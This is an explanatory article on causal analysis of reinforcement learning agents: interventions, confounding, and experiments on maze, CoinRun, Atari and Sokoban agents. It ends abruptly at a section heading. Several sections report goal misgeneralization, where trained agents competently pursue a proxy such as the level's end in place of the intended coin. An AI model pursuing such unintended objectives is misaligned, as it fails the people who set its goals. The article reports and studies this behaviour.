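# Separating cause from effect in reinforcement learning agents, from design to deployment

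## Causes, effects and learning agents

The causal study of reinforcement learning agents is about what makes a trained agent act as it does and what its actions bring about. Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score, and changes so that it scores higher in future. Engineers have trained game players, robots, recommender systems and language models this way. A high score is not enough to establish what caused it, because the agent may rely on something that merely coincided with success during training, and an improvement that follows its actions might have happened without them.

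Causal inference is the branch of statistics and computer science that studies cause and effect. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) write that it has developed with virtually no contact with reinforcement learning. They argue that this separation is artificial, because every environment in which an agent learns is a set of causes and effects, whether or not anyone writes them down.

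### The reinforcement learning loop

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. For example, an agent might book visits for the doctors of a small town. Each week it reads a resident's record (the observation) and either books that resident a visit or does not (the action). It receives a reward of 1 if the resident is well a week later, and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule, often a neural network, that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the reward.

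*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard notation. At step t, the environment is in state s, the agent chooses an action a and receives a reward rₜ = R(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent seeks a policy that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) gives later rewards less weight. The agent may observe only part of the state, as a medical record shows only part of a person's health.

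Training algorithms estimate these quantities statistically from experience. Most residents of the town are healthy and earn the agent its reward whatever it does, so a policy can collect a lot of reward that its actions did not cause.

### A causal model of a visit to the doctor

People who visit the doctor are more likely to be ill, but keeping them away would not cure them. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, uses this old example to argue against judging an act by the probability of a good outcome given that act. People who followed this rule would avoid the doctor to lower the probability that they are seriously ill, and would tamper with barometers to prevent storms.

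A causal model shows where the rule goes wrong. It consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a function that determines its value from its direct causes and chance. The model of the invented town has three variables, each either 0 or 1: I (the resident is ill this week), V (the resident visits the doctor) and L (the resident is ill a week later). Three independent random numbers, U₁, U₂ and U₃, represent chance, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

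- I = 1 if U₁ < 0.2, and 0 otherwise.
- V = 1 if U₂ < 0.1 + 0.5 × I, and 0 otherwise.
- L = 1 if U₃ < 0.05 + I × (0.65 − 0.3 × V), and 0 otherwise.

The equations describe a town where a fifth of residents are ill. Of the ill, 60 per cent visit the doctor, compared with 10 per cent of the well. An ill resident who stays at home has a 70 per cent chance of being ill the next week, and a visit cuts that to 40 per cent. Well residents have a 5 per cent chance whether or not they visit. Each equation runs in only one direction. Illness is an input to the function for visits, but visits are not an input to the function for this week's illness.

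The causal graph is a drawing of the model, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here the arrows are I → V, I → L and V → L. The graph leaves out the model's numbers, so many models share the same graph. This makes it useful in practice, because people often know roughly what affects what long before they know by how much.

For a town of 1,000 people the equations give, on average, these counts:

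| This week | Residents | Of these, ill a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, visits the doctor | 120 | 48 |
| Ill, stays at home | 80 | 56 |
| Well, visits the doctor | 80 | 4 |
| Well, stays at home | 720 | 36 |

Of the 200 visitors 120 are ill, so P(ill | visit) = 0.6. Among the 800 who stay at home the figure is 0.1.

Suppose somebody makes the whole town visit. This intervention, written do(V = 1), replaces the model's second equation with V = 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. The equation for I does not contain V, so a fifth of the town is still ill: P(ill | do(visit)) = 0.2. Forbidding all visits, do(V = 0), also gives 0.2. On the graph, the intervention removes only the arrow from I into V. Randomised trials intervene on real patients in the same way. A coin toss replaces whatever used to decide the treatment, so *A Causal Framework for Making Individualized Treatment Decisions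 in Oncology* represents a trial as the removal of all arrows into the treatment.

Putting an agent in charge is also an intervention, but it replaces the equation with a rule instead of a constant. If the booking agent can see who is ill and books exactly those people, the second equation becomes V = I, and 12 per cent of the town is ill a week later. If it cannot see illness and copies the town's habits by booking a random fifth of residents, the figure is 16.8 per cent. It was 14.4 per cent when residents decided for themselves, because they knew how they felt. Bareinboim and colleagues point out more generally that copying how often somebody acts may not reproduce their results if they could see more than the copier can.

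The notation do(V = 1) does not specify how the visit comes about, and some epidemiologists object to that. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* discusses Hernán and Taubman's argument that the effect of obesity on mortality has no definite value, because losing weight through diet may have different consequences from losing it through exercise. The same worry applies to "a visit", which could be ten hurried minutes or a full examination, and to any other variable that an experimenter can set in several ways.

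### Seeing, doing and imagining

Causal questions come in three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues label seeing, doing and imagining. Each needs more knowledge than the one before.

Questions about association concern how often things occur together. The notation is P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where x occurred. Records are enough to answer these questions, such as how many of the residents the booking agent booked last year were ill a week later.

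P(y | do(x)) is the probability of outcome y if the agent takes action x. For example, it could be the probability that a resident will be ill next week if the agent books her a visit. Researchers can estimate this probability directly from an experiment, but to estimate it from records they must make assumptions about the causal graph.

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in a particular past episode if something had been different. Suppose a resident was ill, the agent did not book her a visit, and a week later she was still ill. Her continued illness means that her U₃ was below 0.7. With a visit (V = 1), she would have stayed ill only if U₃ was below 0.4. A number below 0.7 has a 4 in 7 chance of being below 0.4, so the probability that a visit would have cured her is 3 in 7, or about 43 per cent. That is lower than the 60 per cent for ill residents in general,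 because her failure to recover at home is a sign of a stubborn case.

This last answer depends on an assumption in the model that no trial could check: the same number U₃ decides what happens to her with a visit and without one. A second model could use a separate, independent chance number for the outcome of a visit. It would give the same probabilities of seeing and doing as the first, but its answer here would be 60 per cent. Engineers can replay an episode in a simulator with the same random numbers and a different action, but nobody can replay a resident's week.

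### Confounders and the adjustment formula

The example is constructed so that doctor visits help people who are ill and do nothing to anyone else. Yet visits look harmful in the table, where 52 of the 200 visitors (26 per cent) are ill a week later, against 92 of the 800 who stayed at home (11.5 per cent). This happens because this week's illness both sends people to the doctor and makes them more likely to be ill next week. It is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together whether or not one affects the other.

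If somebody has recorded the confounder, a formula removes its influence. Write x for the visit, y for later illness and z for illness this week. Under the intervention, the ordinary rules of probability allow a split by z:

P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

where Σz means adding up over all values of z. Two substitutions get rid of the do. Visiting does not change who was ill beforehand, so P(z | do(x)) = P(z). And among people with the same z, nothing connects x and y any more except the effect of x itself, so seeing a visit and imposing one come to the same thing: P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | x, z). The result is the adjustment formula:

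P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | x, z) P(z)

For the town, the formula gives a later illness rate of 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.12 with a visit and 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.18 without, so visits lower later illness by a third. The misleading comparison averaged the same four rates but weighted them by P(z | x), the share of ill people among those who visited or among those who stayed at home, instead of the share of ill people in the whole town.

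Da Costa Cunha and colleagues write the same contrast for an agent in state s with a hidden confounder u. The reward associated with an action weights each u by P(u | s, a), while the reward caused by the action weights each u by P(u | s). The difference largely disappears for an agent that learns from its own actions, because those actions are themselves interventions under conditions that Briglia (2026) calls restrictive in *Causal Learning and Reasoning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

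The formula is correct only if z is chosen well, and *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* sets two conditions for this. No variable in z may be a direct or indirect effect of x. z must also block every back-door path, meaning every route between x and y, along arrows in either direction, that starts with an arrow into x. The town has one such route, V ← I → L, and holding I fixed blocks it. Another cause of both visits and later illness, such as poverty, would add a second route. If that cause were unrecorded, the formula would give a wrong answer and nothing in the table would show the error.

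*Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2011) shows that data alone cannot determine which variables belong in z. In its example, half of 80 patients take a drug. Overall, 50 per cent recover with the drug and 40 per cent without it, but the rates are 60 and 70 per cent among men, and 20 and 30 per cent among women. If men are more likely both to take the drug and to recover, sex is a confounder. Adjusting for it gives recovery rates of 40 per cent with the drug and 50 per cent without, so the drug does harm. Now suppose the same data come from a different causal graph, in which the two groups are patients with high and low blood pressure after treatment, and the drug affects blood pressure. Adjusting for blood pressure would hide part of the drug's effect, so the overall comparison, which favours the drug, is the right one.

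*Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* also warns that adjusting for a variable that both x and y affect opens a misleading path between them where none existed. Suppose the surgery keeps files only on people who visited or were ill a week later. In those files, everyone who stayed at home was ill, compared with 26 per cent of the visitors, so seeing the doctor looks highly effective.

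The formula also requires every combination of x and z to occur in the data, for each z found in the population. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a clinic that violates this condition. Its doctors give treatment 1 to all patients below a certain age and treatment 0 to all older patients, who do not recover on either treatment. Suppose 40 per cent of all patients would recover if everyone received treatment 0, and 30 per cent if everyone received treatment 1. The records would show 37.5 per cent of patients recovering on treatment 1 and none on treatment 0. Recording the patients' ages would not help, because the formula needs the recovery rate of younger patients on treatment 0, and none of them received it. A simple count would reveal this problem, but it can't establish that z blocks every back-door path, which is a claim about the world that needs a separate argument.

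### Causes of behaviour and effects of actions

In the causal graph of a working agent, the action is downstream of the training data, the reward, the observation and whatever the network computes from that observation. It is upstream of the visit, the resident's health and next month's records. A researcher studying the causes of the agent's behaviour treats the action as the effect y and varies something upstream, while one studying the effects of its actions treats the action as the cause x and observes what changes downstream.

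Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. Suppose nearly every ill resident in the training records has a note saying that they telephoned the surgery. A policy that books visits based on the note and one that books them based on symptoms would make almost the same decisions and earn almost the same reward. Adding the note to a healthy resident's record would distinguish them, because only the first policy would book a visit, but this test would not show whether visits help anybody. A trial of the bookings could show that they cut illness by a third without revealing that the policy relies on the note. That reliance could go unnoticed until the surgery moves to online booking and the notes stop.

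### Where to intervene

An experimenter can reach into this graph at six places, and the choice decides which question the result answers.

- The environment. In a simulated town, an engineer can make residents ill without having them telephone. The change runs through everything downstream, the record and the reward included.
- The agent's inputs. Here the experimenter edits the record and leaves the resident alone, which isolates what the policy responds to. An edited record may be unlike anything in training, though, and then a strange decision may be a reaction to the strangeness.
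- The agent's internal state. Overwriting numbers inside the network, between record and decision, can establish whether an internal estimate of illness drives the booking or only accompanies it.
- The training data. Deleting the telephone notes and training again tests where a habit came from. It costs at least one new training run, and usually several, because chance alone makes two runs differ.
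- The objective. The engineer could reward visits in place of health and compare the policies that result. Part of this work needs no training at all, since an agent's incentives, roughly what it would gain by influencing, can be read off a causal graph.
- The deployment. Switching the agent on in some towns, chosen at random, and leaving it off in others measures what it does to real people. If the agent goes on learning, its bookings also shape the records that it learns from next. This is a feedback loop, and a test on a fixed set of old records leaves it out.

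## Testing what a trained maze agent responds to

A simulator lets an experimenter change an agent's surroundings while keeping everything else the same. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) used one to study agents that collect rewards in small mazes. They treated each agent as a black box, changing what it encountered and recording what it did without looking inside its neural network. They note that an analyst could also intervene on the network.

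The mazes are deliberately simple. In most of them, the researchers already knew how the agents differed because they had trained or built them differently, so the experiments test the method as much as the agents.

### From a simulator to a causal model

Everything random in the simulator depends on a seed, a number that determines where objects appear and which action the agent takes when its policy is random. Two runs with the same seed and start are identical. An analyst can therefore rewind an episode to any step, change one thing (for example, put a lava tile next to the agent) and let the episode continue. The new episode matches the original up to that step, so any later difference comes from the change.

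The analyst first experiments with the agent, which suggests questions to ask. She then picks a few variables, such as where the reward is and which way the agent turned, and writes a causal model that connects them. This model is far simpler than the program it describes. It leaves out the individual steps and the neural network, and one variable may summarize a whole episode.

Next she estimates the model's probabilities by running the simulator many times, usually about 1,000 in these experiments, and counting how often each outcome occurs. Each run is called a rollout. If she wants to force an event that would never happen by itself, the existing rollouts contain no examples of what follows, so she has to run new ones from that point. Finally she queries the model using software that applies rules such as the adjustment formula, and she can check the answers in the simulator.

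An estimate of 0.996 recurs in the results and can mean that the agent never failed. Déletang and colleagues start each count from a flat prior, which for two outcomes amounts to adding one imaginary case of each, so an agent that turned left in all of 250 rollouts would get 251/252, or 0.996. They give no confidence intervals and warn that small samples could hide rare failures. The main contrasts below are far too large for chance to explain, since an estimate near 0.5 from 500 rollouts has a standard error of only about 0.02.

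### The pill or the floor

The grass-sand maze is shaped like a T. A reward pill lies at the left or right end of the crossbar, and the whole floor is either grass or sand. Agent A trained in only two versions: sand with the pill on the left, and grass with the pill on the right. Agent B trained in all four combinations. Both agents reached the pill about 99 per cent of the time in agent A's two mazes.

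Watching them for longer would not help, because "go to the pill" and "go left on sand and right on grass" produce the same movements in these two mazes. The adjustment formula also fails, because a pill on the left never occurs with a grass floor, just as the clinic never gave younger patients treatment 0.

The experimenters created the missing combinations by picking one of the two mazes at random, then deciding at random whether to move the pill to the other end. The formula, which adjusts for the floor, now has data for every term.

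They also intervened on the floor in the same way. These are the results:

| Probability that the agent goes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| left, when it is seen with the pill on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| right, when it is seen with the pill on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| left, under do(pill left) | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| right, under do(pill right) | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| left, under do(floor grass) | 0.996 | 0.515 |
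| right, under do(floor sand) | 0.987 | 0.497 |

Agent B goes to the pill whatever the floor, while agent A goes to the side that the floor indicated in training. Agent A scored 0.536 because about half of the mazes in that test still matched its training, and it almost always succeeded in those. The score does not mean that it turned at random, since its success rate in the mismatched mazes was only about 2 per cent. That rate is a calculation that is not in the paper. The two figures for the moved pill add up to 1.009, and agent A's success in matched mazes accounts for about 0.99 of that.

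The floor labels contradict the description of the training. An agent trained with the pill on the left when the floor was sand should go left on sand, but in the table agent A goes left on grass. The paper's next experiment has a similar inconsistency: the main text pairs grass with a reward on the right, while a figure caption pairs it with a reward on the left, and the results fit the caption. Perhaps grass meant left in both experiments and the labels in the text are reversed. The conclusion holds either way, because agent A still follows the floor.

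Moving the pill showed that agent A does not respond to it, but did not identify the floor as the cause of the agent's behavior. The analysts tested the floor because it visibly changes, and they concede that finding the confounder can be much harder in other environments.

### A push in the corridor

In the floor-memory maze, a single tile of grass or sand at the start of a wide corridor indicates which end holds the reward. The agent sees only one tile around itself, so the cue is out of sight long before the turn. Agent a has an LSTM, a network layer that carries information from one step to the next. Agent b has no such layer, so it cannot remember anything. Both still find the reward, agent a with probability 0.996 for either cue and agent b with probability 0.990 for one cue and 0.977 for the other.

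Agent b manages this by moving to one side of the corridor when it sees the cue. From then on its position records the cue, so it only has to follow the wall. In the causal graph, one path runs from the cue through the position to the final turn, and a direct arrow from the cue to the turn would represent internal memory. An observer cannot tell whether the direct arrow exists, because agent a also walks along the side where the reward is.

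Near the end of the corridor, the experimenters pushed the agent across to the opposite wall. Agent a returned and found the reward as reliably as before, with a success rate of 0.996 for both cues. Agent b's success rate fell to 0.107 for one cue and 0.004 for the other, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, because it kept following a wall, which now led to the wrong end.

The experimenters could tell the agent that remembers the cue from the one that follows the wall only by changing an agent's position after it had chosen a side based on the cue. If they had swapped the cue tile at the start instead, both agents would have changed sides and then turned the other way.

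### Where in the room an agent fails

The pick-up room is a plain square with a reward somewhere in it. Agent A trained with the reward anywhere in the room, and agent B trained with it only in the southern quadrant. If a tester also puts the reward in the southern quadrant, both agents look competent, with success rates of 0.988 for A and 0.965 for B.

The experimenters then moved the reward to each quadrant in turn. Agent A collected between 0.985 and 0.988 of the rewards in every quadrant. Agent B collected 0.986 in the south, 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north. Its average of about 0.61 is misleading, because the agent is excellent in the south and poor in the north, the quadrant furthest away. Déletang and colleagues take the decline with distance as a sign that some of the skill carried over to nearby places. They do not explain why the east is so much worse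 than the west. To explain that, an analyst would need a finer grid of reward positions and probably another hypothesis.

### Which agent leads

In the mimic environment, unlike in the earlier examples, the analyst does not know which way the causal arrows could run. A blue and a red agent stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. The leader chooses at random, and the other agent tries to copy it within the same time step. The analyst has to work out which agent is the leader.

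If the imitator fails to match the leader 10 per cent of the time, both step left in 45 per cent of episodes, both step right in 45 per cent, and each of the two mismatches occurs in 5 per cent. These figures are the same whoever leads, so even a million recorded episodes would leave the probability that blue leads at its initial 0.5.

Now the analyst forces the red agent to step left. If red leads, blue copies it and steps left with probability 0.9. If blue leads, blue takes no notice and steps left with probability 0.5. The forced step itself says nothing about who leads, because the analyst chose it, so it drops out of the calculation. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that blue leads:

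- If blue also steps left, it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.357.
- If blue steps right, it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.833.

The paper reports 0.361 and 0.823, calculated from probabilities estimated with 1,000 rollouts. It describes the imitator slightly differently, as an agent that takes a random action 10 per cent of the time. Taken literally, this would produce a mismatch in only 5 per cent of episodes, because half of the random actions would match by chance. The two answers would then be 0.345 and 0.909. The reported numbers fit a 10 per cent mismatch rate much better.

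A single push leaves plenty of doubt, but repeated pushes can reduce it. With the same rates, each match multiplies the odds that red leads by 1.8, so five matches in a row would raise the probability from 50 to about 95 per cent. Each mismatch divides the odds by five.

The causal model for this test includes both hypotheses, so the analyst can use it to compare them. The analyst cannot use it to test a hypothesis that was left out, for example that both agents follow some third signal.

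### The route through the key

The most complicated experiment tests for an effect along one path in the causal graph. A room contains a key and a door with a reward behind it. The door is sometimes open and sometimes closed, and the agent needs the key to open it when it's closed. Agent A trained with both open and closed doors. Agent B trained only with closed doors, and collects the key whether or not it needs it. Since both agents nearly always get the reward, the experiment tests whether the state of the door affects the reward by changing whether the agent collects the key.

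A path-specific effect is the part of a cause's effect that passes along one chosen path. Here, the path of interest is door (D) → key (K) → reward (R). D also affects R directly, because an open door lets the agent through without a key.

| Probability | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| reward, under do(key taken) | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| reward, under do(key not taken) | 0.497 | 0.334 |
| takes the key, under do(door closed) | 0.998 | 0.998 |
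| takes the key, under do(door open) | 0.513 | 0.996 |
| reward, with the door closed | 0.960 | 0.988 |
| reward, with the door open | 0.995 | 0.995 |

The key greatly affects whether agent A gets the reward. When an intervention determines whether the agent takes the key, it gets the reward in 97.9 per cent of episodes with the key and 49.7 per cent without it. Observation alone does not show this effect, because the door is a confounder: agent A leaves the key behind almost only when the door is open. In the observed episodes, it gets the reward 97.4 per cent of the time when it takes the key and 98.9 per cent when it does not. Closing the door raises the share of episodes in which agent A takes the key from 51.3 to 99.8 per cent, but makes almost no difference to agent B.

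Déletang and colleagues chain the two links together. For each state d of the door they compute

f(d) = Σk P(R = 1 | do(K = k)) P(K = k | do(D = d))

For agent A with the door closed, this is 0.979 × 0.998 + 0.497 × 0.002 = 0.978. With the door open, it is 0.979 × 0.513 + 0.497 × 0.487 = 0.744. The difference, 0.234, is the reported effect along the route. For agent B the difference is 0.001, so the door has almost no effect through the key.

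The contrast between the agents is sound, but the size of agent A's effect is hard to interpret. The formula applies the 0.497 for an agent without the key to every room, but that figure is an average over rooms with an open door, where the agent almost always succeeds, and rooms with a closed door, where it almost always fails.

The following check is not in the paper. It keeps the door's direct influence fixed at one state d and changes only how often the agent takes the key:

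[P(K = taken | do(D = closed)) − P(K = taken | do(D = open))] × [P(R = 1 | K = taken, D = d) − P(R = 1 | K = not taken, D = d)]

The first bracket is 0.998 − 0.513 = 0.485. If d is closed, the second bracket lies between 0.96, agent A's success rate with closed doors, and 1, assuming no agent passes a closed door without the key. The effect is then 0.47 to 0.49. If d is open, the key makes no difference and the effect is about 0. The published 0.234 is close to the average of these two effects but matches neither. Chaining average effects along a route gives the right answer if the key helps equally whether the door is open or closed, but here it helps only when the door is closed.

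If agent A faced a closed door but took the key only as often as it does when the door is open, its success rate would fall from 0.96 to about 0.49. The door's overall effect doesn't show this. Agent A succeeds only 3.5 percentage points less often with closed doors than with open ones, because closing the door lowers its success rate by about 50 points and its extra trips to the key raise it by about 47.

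Two details in the table don't fully fit the paper's description of the agents. Agent A supposedly takes the key only when the door is closed, but it also takes the key in half of the rooms with an open door. Agent B's 0.334 is lower than expected, given that the door is open in half of the rooms. This suggests that agent B often fails to walk through an open door when it doesn't have the key, which would not be surprising, since it never trained with an open door.

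A further experiment in the paper, with two gated rooms, is about a counterfactual for a single past episode.

### The same failure in a larger game

A failure is easy to stage in a maze with two kinds of floor. CoinRun is a harder test, because *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it specifically to measure how well agents cope with new levels. In this platform game, a computer generates each new level. The character starts at the far left, must get past obstacles and enemies, and earns its only reward from a coin at the far right.

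Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had trained on thousands of different levels, but the coin was always at the end, so they had no reason to learn about the coin itself. The coin's position has the same role here as the floor in the grass-sand maze.

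The paper calls this goal misgeneralization. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if, in a new setting, it still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on. An agent that falls into a pit shows a failure of capability instead. To make the distinction exact, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path is under a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward with how probable it is under a mixture of arbitrary fixed policies. Goal misgeneralization requires low reward and a higher probability under the first mixture. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a misgeneralizing policy was goal-directed, and 0.067 for a policy that had memorized its moves. The calculation is impractical for a game of CoinRun's size, so the evidence there comes from behaviour.

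The number of coins collected is a poor measure of that behaviour. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, an agent trained with the coin always on the right picked up 59.13 per cent of randomly placed coins. A baseline agent that ignored the coin still picked up 55.50 per cent, because the coin often lay in its way. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may come merely from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

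The agents might also have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level, where the coin used to be, rather than to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so the critic and the part of the system that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

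Randomising the coin's position in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and in a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough. But small changes to training are not always enough. In a maze where Langosco and colleagues placed cheese near one corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region that could contain the cheese was quite large.

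### Atari games made easier

The problem persists. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on Atari video games, a standard benchmark on which reinforcement learning had long beaten people. In the tennis game Pong, the computer opponent moves up and down with the ball, and earlier work had found that agents use the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball is. Maps of which parts of the screen influence the agent look reassuring because they highlight the ball and both paddles, but they don't reveal this shortcut. The experimenters instead changed the game's memory while it was running, so that the opponent stood still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent.

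They built more than 224 such variations for over 33 games, most of them intended to make the game easier. This addresses the objection that moving coins or swapping floors may simply make the task harder. About 130 people practised 15 of the games and then tried one variation of each. Their scores rose on 13 games, dipped slightly on one and fell clearly on another. Agents trained with IMPALA, the algorithm Déletang and colleagues used for their mazes, lost more than half of their performance on 10 of the 15, and the other standard deep-learning algorithms did worse.

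However, a change that makes a game easier for people can still be unfamiliar to the agent. People already know what stationary cars are, while the agent has only seen moving traffic. The lower scores are good evidence that these agents depend on features of the original game that people can do without, but they do not identify which features. The Pong test comes closer to doing so because it changes one suspected cause without changing the ball.

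### Who thinks of the hypotheses?

The most serious objection to this approach is that someone must suspect a feature matters before testing it, as with the floor, the corridor wall and the opponent's paddle. Déletang and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They call finding the right hypotheses and experiments the main challenge, and say it is unclear how automation could scale the process up.

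One way to address the problem is to search for revealing situations during training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, first explain why ordinary training misses them. Suppose the intended goal and the substitute call for different behaviour in a fraction α of the training levels, and the return in each level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that follows the substitute in those levels but plays perfectly in the rest loses at most α in average return. If training accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, it may accept this one when α ≤ ε.

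Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the reward a policy gets in a level and the reward the best policy would get there. An adversary, another part of the training program, keeps choosing levels where the agent's regret is high. If the agent ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, the adversary will place the cheese somewhere else, without anyone having to identify corners as the problem. In theory, a policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret is also within ε of optimal on any mixture of the available levels. In experiments on grid worlds, the existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still failed. The method also needs a simulator that can produce levels that expose the agent's mistakes, and a reward that is correct in those levels.

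An analyst who receives a finished agent cannot retrain it. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) presents an algorithm for this case that queries the agent. The user supplies a vocabulary of facts about the world, and the agent supplies the names of its actions. The algorithm then looks for each action's preconditions, the facts that must hold before the action can work, and its effects. Even two actions and five facts allow 7¹⁰ possible models, about 280 million, which is too many to test one by one.

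A robot that drives trucks between depots could be described by three models: it can drive a truck away from a depot only if the depot is blue, only if it is not blue, or regardless of its colour. The algorithm looks for a starting situation and a plan for which two of these models predict different results, such as driving away from a depot that is not blue. The robot carries out the plan in a simulator, and the algorithm records how many steps succeeded and the final state. If the truck drives off, the algorithm can rule out the model that requires blue and every more detailed model with the same requirement, which can be a vast number.

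Verma and Srivastava (2021), in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, argue that the model their algorithm learns is causal because the algorithm sets the starting situation and the actions itself. A program that learned only from records of trucks leaving blue depots could conclude that the colour matters. In tests on ten standard planning problems, the algorithm needed between 17 queries (for a problem with 5 facts and 3 actions) and 535 (for one with 100 facts and 10 actions). It is guaranteed to find the correct model if actions have predictable results, the whole state is visible and the agent does not change during the questioning.

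It would not have solved the grass-sand maze, for two reasons. It can only use facts in the user's vocabulary, so a user who did not think to list the floor would never learn whether it mattered. It also tells the agent what to do and observes what happens, which shows what the agent's actions do but not why the agent chooses them.

Later work has relaxed some of the conditions. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2022) has the algorithm discover an agent's high-level capabilities from scratch, because users may not know which questions to ask. *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity* (Verma, Karia and colleagues, 2023) covers settings in which actions have uncertain results. The direct successor, *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues,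 2025), applies the idea to black-box systems that include foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind today's chatbots. Its program uses a tree search to generate test tasks and discards the hypotheses that the results rule out.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) presents an algorithm that takes a sufficiently general agent's policy and the goals it can pursue, and reconstructs an approximate model of how the environment responds to actions. The error shrinks as the agent performs better or can achieve more complex goals. The algorithm recovers what the policy implies about the world, but it takes the goal as an input, so it also leaves open whether agent A is pursuing the pill.

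Language models may be able to propose hypotheses that no user has listed. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) asked GPT-4o, now an old model, to work out the rules of three kinds of hidden system. It did significantly better when it could choose its own inputs than when it only saw recorded examples. The inputs it chose were not always more informative for a separate statistical algorithm given the same data, so part of the benefit may come from testing one's own guesses.

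AI agents now also form and test hypotheses about the features inside neural networks, as in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026). However, *SAEScientist-Bench* (September 2026) found that the best agents came close to human experts at recognising such features but remained clearly behind at causal intervention. A program also cannot directly test a hypothesis written in words. *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026), which deals with choosing costly experiments on hidden systems in general, therefore excludes free-text hypotheses. It accepts only models that a computer can run, so that it can check each one against the full record of experiments and use it to predict the next result. For the grass-sand maze, a person or program would still have to turn "perhaps it follows the floor" into a variable, an arrow and a maze with the pill at the wrong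 end.

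## Testing whether a Sokoban agent's internal plan drives its moves

An experimenter with access to an agent's network can investigate whether something inside it causes the agent's moves or only accompanies them. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this for an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

The player walks around a walled grid, here 8 by 8 squares, and has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

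Some game-playing systems are designed to plan. MuZero, for instance, learns an explicit model of its environment and searches through possible futures before each move. The Sokoban agent is model-free, so its designers gave it neither a model nor a search procedure. It still behaves like a planner, because it solves more levels when experimenters hold it still for a few steps at the start while its network keeps computing. The improvement could come from planning or from a large stock of learned rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

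### The network and the probes

The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, and its memory has the same layout as the board. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers, called activations, for every square, and updates them using the activations at that square and neighbouring squares. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and the memory carries over to the next move.

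Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never).

They looked for these facts with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. For a square with activations g, the probe multiplies each of the 32 activations by a weight and adds up the results. This gives a score wₖ · g for each value k, and the probe predicts the value with the highest score. The researchers trained the weights on 3,000 episodes in which they could see what the agent went on to do. A comparison probe that received the board instead of the activations did far worse, so the good predictions depended partly on computation the agent's network had already done.

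The predictions usually form connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows, with an occasional gap. The paths seem to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the predictions become more accurate while the agent waits. Bush and colleagues also built levels in which the obvious first push seals off a corridor with another box at its far end. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of these levels without waiting. When it was 14 squares long, the agent had to wait three steps to do the same, as expected if a search had to spread back along the corridor.

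### Why a readable plan may be idle

The arrows that show the plan decoded from the agent's activations could predict its moves without causing them. The layout of the board is a confounder because it affects both the activations and the moves.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a probable case of this in another DRC network. One of their probes predicted the next box that the agent would move, with an F1 score of 74.2 per cent (F1 combines the share of cases that a probe finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct). When they edited the activations to change this probe's answer, the agent's behaviour changed to match in only 5.5 per cent of attempts. A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the edit may have been poorly made, but the gap shows that a probe's accuracy does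 not guarantee that editing the activations it reads will change the agent's behaviour.

### Writing in a different plan

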